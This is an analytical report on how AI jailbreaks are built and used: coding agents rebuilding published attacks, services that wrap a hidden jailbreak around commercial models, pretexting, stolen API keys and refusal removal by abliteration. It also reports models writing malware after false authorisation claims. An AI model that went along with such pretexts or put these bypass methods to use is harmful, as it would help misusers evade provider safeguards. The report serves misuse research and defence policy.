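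There is also some evidence that organisations are adopting these frameworks. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes how the company's AI platform uses garak in its safety tests, with separate models to generate the tests and judge the replies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) reports hands-on tests of how well PyRIT handles threats to AI agents, such as false memories and misuse of tools. Attackers would have less need for most of these features, such as reports arranged by industry standard.

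A scan can still give a firm false comfort. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the guide to another open toolkit, warns users not to treat a clean result as proof of safety, because the test covers a limited set of cases and a language model scores them. But an imperfect test is usually better than none, provided that someone reads a sample of the replies. Even a firm that can't retrain the model can act on the results by adding a filter, restricting what the product can do or switching models.

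The same convenience could help people misuse attacks they could not have written themselves. This concern is stronger for frameworks than for research code, because framework developers work hard to remove the obstacles that stop beginners. Someone who cannot program can now probably use a browser interface, or an agent that takes instructions in English, to run TAP or Crescendo against a service for which they have an account.

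How much a framework helps someone who cannot code depends on the target. Against an open-weight model with weak safeguards, it mostly saves effort, because a copied jailbreak or a version of the model without refusals would often be enough. Providers of the best-defended services already know the included attacks, and sending them in bulk puts the user's account at risk. The gain is probably largest for services between these two extremes. TAP had some success on all three of the newer closed models that He and colleagues tested, and a framework could let someone who cannot code get similar results.

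However, many of the requests in such tests are fairly mild, and providers add their strongest filters for subjects where an answer could do the most damage. The evidence does not show that a framework is enough for an unsophisticated misuser on those subjects. It does support keeping the frameworks available, because defenders can use nearly everything in them, while a misuser still needs a service that will answer, an account that the provider doesn't close, and a way to tell whether the answer is correct.

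## Rebuilding attacks from papers with coding agents

A maintained framework contains only the attacks its developers have added. To run anything newer, users have needed either the researchers' code, if it was released, or enough skill to write the program from the paper. Coding agents could remove that need. These are language models that write code, run it, read the error messages and try again, so a person who can't program can leave the programming to them.

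*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to turn 30 published jailbreak attacks into working programs. The aim was to keep safety tests up to date, because engineers who add new attacks to a test suite by hand tend to do so weeks or months after the paper is published.

### Planner, coder and auditor

The system divides the work among several models:

1. The planner, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and the official code if there is any. It writes a detailed plan with every step, every setting and the exact wording of the prompts.
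2. The coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes the program from the plan. It runs the program on at least one request and fixes errors until the run finishes.
3. The auditor, GPT-5.1 Codex, compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it. If a step is missing or different, the coder has to revise. The two repeat this for a limited number of rounds.
4. The system tests the finished program in the same conditions as the paper, as far as possible, and compares the success rates.
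5. If the new rate is more than 10 points too low, another agent, Claude Code, looks for the cause and makes one round of repairs.

The coder and the auditor work from the plan and do not read the paper, so neither is likely to catch the planner's mistakes. Fang and colleagues replaced one model at a time with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. With Kimi as planner, the success rate of a complicated multi-turn attack called GTA fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. Replacing the coder or the auditor lowered the success rate by at most 8.4 percentage points on any of the three attacks tested. However, each figure comes from a single run, so one unusually bad plan could explain the large drop.

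The agents build each attack on a shared library of 2,014 lines, which connects to the models, formats messages, retries failed calls and keeps records. If the whole library counts as part of each program, it supplies 82.5% of the code on average. The rest is the attack itself, usually a few hundred lines. The official repository for ReNeLLM has 2,081 lines and the rebuilt version has 390, but the core of the attack only shrank from 218 lines to 202. The library mostly replaces the supporting code around an attack, which is where a beginner is likely to get stuck.

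### How close the copies came

The agents took an average of 28.2 minutes to build an attack, with times ranging from 3 to 96 minutes. In a sample of 12 attacks, they used an average of 3.86 million tokens per attack, mostly for text that the models had already processed and the provider had stored. At the token prices assumed earlier, each attack would cost less than $13, even without the usual discount for stored text.

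The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out in that average. Ignoring the sign, the average gap was 5.7 points. The gaps ranged from −16 points, for an attack that reached 56% instead of the published 72%, to +20 points, for one that rose from 68% to 88%, partly because the rebuilt version retried more reliably. A program that beats its published rate by 20 points is not an accurate copy, but the higher rate is no drawback for someone who wants to misuse it.

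The repair step also raises the average, because it applies only to attacks that score too low and keeps the repaired version only if it scores at least as well as the version before repair. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, it reduced the average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without it, the average across all 30 attacks would have been a shortfall of between one and two points.

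Some of the variation is probably chance. Many of the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests tests with about 50 requests. If an attack's true rate is 85%, two tests of that size can easily differ by five points or more. Fang and colleagues therefore checked four of the programs by hand against the official code. All four passed, with small differences in settings and some unused extra code. The eight paper-only attacks had no official code to compare with.

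### Attacks with and without official code

The agents could consult official code for 22 of the 30 attacks, and the success rates of these attacks averaged 2.0 points above the published figures. For the other eight, the agents had only the paper's text, and success rates averaged 4.5 points below the published figures. All eight still succeeded on at least 75% of requests to GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

The two groups contain different attacks, so the code may not be the cause of the difference between them. For a fairer comparison, Fang and colleagues built five attacks twice, once with the official code and once without. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers.

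| Attack | Lines in the version built with official code | Points gained from having the code |
|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 118 | 5.3 |
| ABJ | 501 | 5.2 |
| SATA-ELP | 665 | 10.1 |
| SATA-MLM | 665 | 34.8 |
| GTA | 1,385 | 48.6 |

EquaCode is little more than a template, so the paper contains nearly all of it. GTA runs a long conversation with many settings, and the version built from the paper alone lost about half of the attack's success rate. The official code mostly helped with details that the papers leave out, such as default values, retries and the exact format of a reply. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), who trained an AI agent to replicate research papers, also observe that replication typically reveals such omissions.

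The 20-point difference may be too large, because the selection favoured attacks whose versions with code had beaten their published rates by the most. But all five attacks had public code that may have been in the models' training data. If it was, the paper-only versions would look better than rebuilt versions of attacks whose code was never public.

### Working code against newer models

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 programs on ten models, using the same AdvBench requests throughout and GPT-4o to judge the responses. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.5% on GPT-4o. On GPT-5.1, the newest closed model in the test, it was 29.5%, and six of the attacks never succeeded. On the open-weight gpt-oss-120B it was 9.1%, and half the attacks never succeeded. GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-120B both date from 2025, so a faithful copy of an old attack may do even worse against the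 flagship models of December 2026.

A score of zero doesn't always mean that a model can resist the attack. The rebuilt TAP succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-4o and on none to GPT-5.1, yet He and colleagues got answers to 50% of their requests when they ran TAP on GPT-5. OpenAI may have made GPT-5.1 more resistant, but the two teams also used different requests and settings. A beginner whose rebuilt attack fails can't easily tell whether the model resisted it or the code is faulty.

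Someone who has all 30 programs also needs only one to work, so the best attack's success rate matters more to them than the average. The best attack succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, and the best on gpt-oss-120B succeeded on 82%. Coding agents make it easy to collect many attacks, including ones so recent that providers may not have responded to them yet, but the user would still have to find the one that works. Many AdvBench requests are mild, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks work on subjects that providers protect with separate classifiers.

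### Broken code and missing skills

For attacks that only send prompts, broken research code is no longer much of a barrier. The agents read the official code for details but did not have to install or run it, so outdated packages were not a problem. The test excluded white-box attacks such as GCG because the library cannot handle gradients. Those attacks would also still need a GPU that can hold the target model.

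Jailbreak Foundry is weaker evidence that agents can replace programming skill, because specialists designed the setup the agents worked in. Fang and colleagues wrote the library and many pages of instructions. They chose papers that reported results on two standard sets of requests, which gave the system a published success rate to aim for. Their agents also had working accounts with several AI companies. A beginner who asks a coding agent to turn a paper into a working program starts with much less.

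But Fang and colleagues published their code, and the paper includes the full instructions for the agents. A beginner's task is therefore closer to installing another framework than to building a team of agents, and a coding agent can help with the installation too. The researchers acknowledge that the system may make misuse easier and call for responsible release practices.

No beginners took part in the test. The closest evidence is from *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, which studied simple cyberattacks rather than jailbreaks. In that study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code written by AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared the results task by task, also showed an advantage for those with the code, but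 it was not statistically significant.

The code helped, but by less than one step. In Che and colleagues' results, weaker participants gained the most, with those below the 60th percentile closing 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain may be chance, since people who score badly on one set of tasks tend to score closer to average on another.

Agents have improved a lot since then, and they can now both write and run the code. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking puzzles that novices could not solve in eight hours with the help of August 2025 chatbots. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. RAND notes that some non-technical users may still find the installation daunting, but that this is quickly becoming less of an obstacle, partly because chatbots can explain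 the steps. Unlike someone solving a puzzle, an agent attacking a closed service has no guarantee that a solution exists or that it will know when it has found one. It also can't stop the provider from closing the account.

### Whether coding agents refuse

A company that sells a coding agent could train it to refuse to build jailbreaks. Refusals evidently did not prevent the work in *Jailbreak Foundry*, where commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI planned, wrote and checked all 30 attacks. The instructions accurately described the job as research engineering. Someone planning misuse could describe it the same way, and the model would have little basis for telling them apart from an honest researcher, because both would ask for the same program.

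Newer models may be more likely to refuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from papers. The team also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused. Biology is one of the subjects Anthropic guards most closely, so Fable 5 might be less likely to refuse to write an attack on a chatbot.

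One company's refusals don't help much if another company's agent will do the work. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, all attempted the biological tools. A user can also divide a task into harmless-looking pieces. Che and colleagues found that ten models rarely refused requests made one step at a time, even though they identified the safety concerns when asked separately.

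An open-weight model also lets the user get around a company's account bans, although most people would have to rent access to the leading ones. Fang and colleagues replaced only one commercial model at a time, so their results do not show how well a team of only open-weight models would perform.

### Publishing a paper without its code

Keeping the code private still gives some protection, but how much depends on the attack. In the comparison of five attacks, it lowered success rates by between 5 and 49 points. For a simple template, the paper contains nearly everything needed to run the attack. A complicated attack such as GTA is harder to rebuild well, and a beginner may not realise that a copy works only half as often as the original. Even that success rate may be enough for someone who wants a single answer.

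Muthupandiyan and colleagues found a similar pattern with much more demanding software. They gave each agent 12 hours, one modest GPU, the training data and either the full paper or only its abstract. They scored each rebuilt tool on one of the original's functions.

- For a closed-source tool that designs molecules, every agent came close to the published score or beat it, even from the abstract. This was the simplest of the three tools, and the score measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid.
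- For ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, the agents averaged 92.2% of the original's score with the paper and 84.5% with the abstract. The official training code, run within the same limits, reached 89%.
- For RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool, no agent clearly succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highly, but its program mostly looked up known protein structures instead of generating new ones.

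Attempts cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. For ProteinMPNN, an agent with the paper did about as well as the original code would have on the same hardware. Some of this performance may come from memory, since the tool has been public since 2022 and an automated check found signs of recalled details in 17 of the 24 attempts. The policy concern, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), is that developers who hold back details to prevent misuse may be relying on a weak safeguard.

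Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not by itself give developers control over what a tool can do. They suggest considering control of the data instead, because the agents could not have trained anything without it. In a jailbreak paper, the nearest equivalent to the data is the wording of the prompts. Fang and colleagues instruct their planner to search the appendices for prompts and copy them exactly, because they are often essential to the attack. An agent therefore has most of what it needs to rebuild an attack when a paper includes the prompts but not the code.

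Hagendorff and colleagues withheld the system prompt that their attacking models depended on. A coding agent could easily write a program that passes messages between two models, but it would not have that prompt. Withholding the prompt protects more than withholding the code, but it also makes the results much harder for other researchers to check.

Coding agents also change Zou and colleagues' argument for releasing GCG, which was that any dedicated team could have found the method anyway. For attacks that only send prompts, one person with a few subscriptions may now be enough. Releasing the code then adds less to what a misuser can already do, while releasing the paper adds more because it can now help people who could never have programmed the attack themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that a paper without code often prompts others to write the missing tool, and writing it can now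 take half an hour.

Defenders can rebuild attacks just as quickly. A company can rebuild a new attack on the day the paper appears and test it on its own models, even if the researchers never released code or the code doesn't run. The company still has to read the results and fix what it finds, which usually takes longer than 28 minutes.

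## What known misusers use instead

Coding agents can rebuild a published attack in half an hour, but most of the misusers whose methods investigators have documented didn't need a published attack. Some told the model a false story, some paid a seller who had already got past the refusals, and others switched to a model that doesn't refuse. Investigators reported no use of a jailbreak search program, such as GCG or PAIR, in any of the cases below.

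### False pretexts and plain requests

The most direct evidence comes from logs on misusers' own computers. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor record what the user types, and security researchers at Cisco Talos collected many of these logs from people who were writing malicious software or running criminal operations. Most of the time, the user just claimed to have permission, for example by saying that they owned the target or were taking part in a hacking competition, and the model complied. The researchers found no encoded requests or other sophisticated tricks. One user saved a false claim of authorisation in the model's memory so that it applied to every later session.

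Another user, who seemed to understand little about programming, pretended to be testing a home network and got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model later objected repeatedly, but it had already written the basic tool, and the user appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. Some refusals held. Models often asked one would-be bug hunter for proof of authorisation, although repeating the pretext sometimes changed the answer.

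A pretext did not make up for a lack of expertise. Talos found that novices produced tools that technically worked but did little, and struggled to improve them, while skilled users built sophisticated systems for breaking into networks.

Providers see similar behaviour on their own services. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group that told Gemini to act as a security expert and gave it a made-up research scenario. In another case, Gemini declined to give a user a detailed answer about weaknesses in a compromised system. The user then posed as a competition participant, got useful help and, according to Google, relied on the same story for several weeks. According to Google's *AI risk and resilience*, the company was still reporting in January 2025 that state-backed groups had largely failed to get past its safeguards.

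People also copy what worked for others. The German broadcaster DW cites two researchers who found supporters of Islamic State and far-right groups sharing prompts and links to chatbot conversations on Telegram, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

Often no jailbreak is needed. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, sent harmful requests to 27 models in a pilot test published in July 2026. It sent each request once, without a jailbreak or a follow-up, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. They answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. About a third of all responses gave more help than an ordinary search would.

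The models complied with 17% of requests that openly stated a harmful aim, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher but left the technical content unchanged. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security and planning.

The pilot included two models that other people had modified to remove their refusals. If every model received the same number of requests, leaving those two out would raise the refusal rate only to about 61%. The average refusal rate is a poor guide to how the leading closed services behave, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight and some were small. Claude was among the safest models in the test. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports separate tests of leading models from February 2026, in which an ordinary conversation was often enough to get dangerous answers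 about weapons.

### Three services for sale

Some people skip even the pretext and pay for a service that answers. Security companies described three such services between July and September 2026.

| | AI Pentest Checker | Kriminal | Luciferus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it offers | Automated search for weaknesses in websites | Chat, plus tools for hacking and fraud | Chat |
| Model behind it | Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5 | Mainly Grok | Possibly Qwen |
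| How it avoids refusals | Standing instructions written by the seller | A fixed jailbreak added to every request | A model without safeguards, according to the seller |
| Price | Free for the first 50 testers | $12.99 to $99 a month | $22 to $75 a month |

The seller of AI Pentest Checker goes by the name Trim. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, traces Trim's progress. In March 2026 Trim posted a free guide on a Russian-language crime forum, with six handwritten methods for getting Claude Opus to help with malware. They relied on professional pretexts and rewording requests that Claude had refused. For requests that Claude still wouldn't answer, Trim suggested several other models. The last resort was to rent a server for about $3 an hour and run a version of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model,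 with its refusals removed.

By June Trim was advertising a product that combines 14 ordinary scanning tools with Claude, which assesses the most serious findings. Trim promised a finished report on any website in under ten minutes. Maor emphasises that Trim adapted the tool's instructions from a leaked system prompt for Claude Fable 5, and calls such prompts the main thing that stops the model from writing malware. That overstates the leak's importance, because knowing the instructions doesn't switch off Fable 5's separate classifiers, and Trim's tool used the older Opus 4.8. Most of the story comes from Trim's own advertising posts, and Maor does not report testing the product or finding anyone harmed by it.

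The evidence on Kriminal is better. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that it is a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model, which its operators deny. The code that the site sends to every visitor's browser lists SpaceXAI's Grok as the main model for all chats and includes links to the accounts where the operators buy credit. The service also revealed its hidden instructions when ThreatDown asked for them. They are one block of text, added to every request, that tells the model to disregard its restrictions. The service also identified itself as Grok, but ThreatDown gives that little weight because the operators could have made it say anything.

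Kriminal claimed on its home page to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. Either most customers barely used it or somebody made up the figures. ThreatDown concludes that such tools give anyone access to frontier AI regardless of skill, but it did not study what buyers managed to do with them.

Luciferus appears to work differently. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found it advertised in August as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claims to have built a 120-billion-parameter model. Sophos couldn't confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer, it supplied the source code. Sophos didn't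 run the code, so the test didn't show whether it worked.

Sellers were already repackaging other companies' models before 2026. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two tools sold as WormGPT that turned out in 2025 to be adaptations of Grok and of a model from the French company Mistral. The security company Rapid7 reports that FraudGPT, on sale since 2023, has also become a basic wrapper around jailbroken commercial models. Most of its buyers use it for routine fraud, such as writing scam messages and designing fake web pages, rather than for complex malware.

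### How one skilled person can supply many unskilled ones

A service like Kriminal removes nearly every barrier for its customers. The operator finds or copies a jailbreak, stores it on a server and opens an account with the model's provider. When a customer types a request on a web page, the server adds the jailbreak, sends both to the model and returns the answer. The customer never sees the jailbreak, needs no GPU or code, and has no account that the provider could ban.

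The cost of finding the jailbreak also becomes trivial when many customers share it. FAR.AI estimated the cost of a first universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, outside biology, at $102 to $206, or $1 to $2 each for 100 subscribers. A seller who can program could use published attack code to find a new jailbreak whenever the provider blocks the old one. The code could therefore help people who can't run it themselves, although the reports on these three services don't indicate that their sellers used it this way.

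The provider can cut off every customer at once by closing the seller's account, and a seller with many customers sends a lot of suspicious requests. SpaceXAI receives Kriminal's requests and could look for the repeated jailbreak. This weakens ThreatDown's argument that Kriminal is resilient because each supplier sees only its own part of the operation, though the argument holds for the companies that handle payments and web traffic. Buyers also have little protection against fraud. Luciferus's website gives different prices from its forum advertisement, and a customer who can't judge code can't tell whether the model is worth paying for.

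Organisations can pass on skills without selling anything. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram factions in Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the former members described using AI for help with weapons, planning, security and reviews of past missions, and that trainers taught commanders to write prompts and get around refusals. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, trainers from Islamic State also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions.

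They described familiar methods. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that members disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects, and Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) also mentions the use of multiple accounts. The organisation taught the fighters these methods, so they did not need to discover them for themselves.

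This evidence is important but hard to date. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the group in 2024, so they may have faced much weaker safeguards than today's. Small Wars Journal dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, but the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The accounts also rest on former fighters' memories. Without transcripts of the conversations, outsiders can't check how often the models refused, or whether a group that already made bombs learned much from the answers.

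### Stolen and resold access

Account bans are a serious obstacle to someone with one account in their own name, but much less of an obstacle to someone using other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a market in stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account. Thieves find them in public code, mobile apps and hacked computers, then use them or sell them to resellers. TechAfrica News (2026) summarises a Google report from February that also describes a black market supplied by exposed keys. Trim's guide told readers where to get a Claude key for $4.

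A stolen key gives the user free computing and makes the activity look like the key owner's. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, breaking into at least 14 political parties, media outlets and other organisations. The activist's own software searched for new keys and switched between them. If the provider blocks a stolen key, the customer loses service and the thief switches to another key. The keys came from customers' systems, so the provider couldn't have prevented the thefts by securing its own systems.

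Resellers can also get answers without a jailbreak by sending refused requests to a second provider with weaker safeguards. One platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Its developer programmed it to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. Anthropic does not say that the scientists intended harm, but the same design would work for customers who did.

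Another group advertised discounted Claude access, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their account details. A beginner looking for an anonymous account could easily become one of its victims.

Google has seen misusers automatically register new accounts and exploit free trials. Like the jailbreak services, these operations take some skill to build but little to use.

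### Models with their refusals removed

A misuser with an open-weight model can largely remove its ability to refuse by editing its weights, a method called abliteration. The edit stops the model from producing activity in its "refusal direction", the pattern linked to refusing. Further training can have a similar effect.

Removing the refusals from a model of moderate size costs little. In 2023 researchers used further training to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to about 1%, using a single graphics card and less than $200. Most misusers don't have to do this themselves, because other people publish modified models on the same sites as the originals. People have removed the refusals from some large open-weight models within days of release, and researchers have shown targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The two modified models in Tech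 Against Terrorism's pilot complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests.

Editing a model to remove its refusals can weaken unrelated abilities, and the outcome is less certain for the largest models. The loss varies, so a buyer can't assume that a modified model performs as well as the original did in published tests.

Some misusers switch to uncensored models. Talos describes a Spanish-speaking hacker who spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The hacker then moved to an uncensored model, which did the work without refusing and copied the database of at least one app, which had more than 1,300 users. Cyberoo, a security company, found forum users who combined closed models such as Claude with abliterated versions of GLM-5 and gave each model a different role.

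How well these models work as substitutes depends on the task. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Kimi K3's safeguards were in place during the test but did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. An abliterated version might do slightly worse.

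A model that gets through 17 steps is more than good enough to write scam messages or simple malware. Only the closed models come close to completing an attack that depends on the last ten steps, so a misuser attempting one would have a reason to jailbreak a closed model. That gap protects any particular task only for a while, since the best open-weight models are just months behind the best closed ones.

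Size is an obstacle too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 GB even when compressed to half a byte each. Holding them in memory requires 18 GPUs with 80 GB each, which would cost $36 an hour at the illustrative $2 per GPU-hour. That is too much hardware for a beginner to manage, but a seller with many customers could afford it. The seller could host a modified version in a country with lax rules, and buyers would need only a web browser.

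### What the absence of published code shows

The simplest explanation for why misusers rarely run academic jailbreak code is that they have easier options. The evidence for this is fairly good, because investigators have seen misusers turn to other methods that cost less, need less skill and often work. For example, someone who can get an answer by claiming to be a researcher doesn't need to spend an hour running code to find a string of gibberish that gets the same answer.

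Misusers are willing to download public AI tools when the tools are useful. Anthropic found several hacking operations using PentAGI or software derived from it. PentAGI is a free program in which AI agents attack computer networks. Google found a group thought to have links to China using two similar programs against a Japanese technology firm. These programs automate the hacking, so they save far more labour than a jailbreak search would. The reports name the programs, which suggests that investigators would have recognised a well-known red-teaming framework if they had found one on a suspect's machine.

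They would have more trouble recognising a single jailbreak that a program wrote. A GCG suffix looks strange enough to stand out in a log, and Talos saw none, but a prompt written by PAIR is ordinary prose, much like a person's. Talos's logs also come from coding tools and might not include a jailbreak search that someone ran separately through an API. A large number of prompts isn't enough to identify such a search either. Google saw one North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts, but the group was using them to analyse known software flaws and check exploits.

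Each type of report misses some misuse. Providers can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. Talos depends on misusers careless enough to leave logs behind, and Cato Networks, ThreatDown and Sophos studied sellers who advertised. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new and says they aren't typical. A beginner who ran an old attack from a framework, got nothing and lost their account is unlikely to appear in any of these reports.

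A small number of cases can also miss uncommon behaviour. If investigators examined 20 randomly chosen misusers and found no attack code, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of misusers had used it, even if they would always recognise it. Real cases aren't chosen at random and investigators may not recognise attack code, so the true limit is looser. The reports are good evidence that published attack code isn't a common method, but weak evidence that nobody uses it, especially skilled people who hide their work.

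### Saving a jailbreak for a stronger model

Skilled attackers may also have jailbreaks that they have not used yet, as *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues with a simple model. Using a jailbreak makes the provider more likely to discover and block it. The provider may also block it while the attacker waits, but a later AI system may be able to do more valuable work for the attacker.

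Suppose that the chance of the jailbreak still working halves every $h$ months, and that AI capabilities double every $\tau$ months. If each doubling adds one unit to the value of a successful misuse, the expected value of waiting $\Delta$ months is

$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

The first factor falls with time and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

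$$\Delta^{*} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right)$$

The essay sets $\tau$ at 4.3 months, based on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. If half of all jailbreaks survive a year, the attacker should wait about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value. If half survive only three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak almost immediately. METR's November 2026 estimate was shorter, about 3.6 months, which makes waiting slightly more attractive.

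The result depends on some strong assumptions. The model compares one use now with one use later, but a criminal who waits a year also gives up a year of income, and many would rather have the money now. Another assumption is that a jailbreak has a fair chance of working on later AI models, but Anthropic blocked the Amazon researchers' jailbreak within weeks. A third is that the value of misuse keeps growing, but a scammer may gain little from an AI that writes better code. Saving a jailbreak makes even less sense against a company that leaves old weaknesses open, because the attacker can use it there without losing it.

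The argument is most plausible for well-funded groups, such as intelligence services, which already stockpile software flaws. It is a reason to think that threat reports underestimate the best attacks and that today's safeguards may be weaker than they look. It has little bearing on unsophisticated misusers, who have no secret jailbreak to save. Jailbreaks generated with published attack code are also poorly suited to stockpiling, because anyone else who runs the same code, including the provider, might find the same weakness first.
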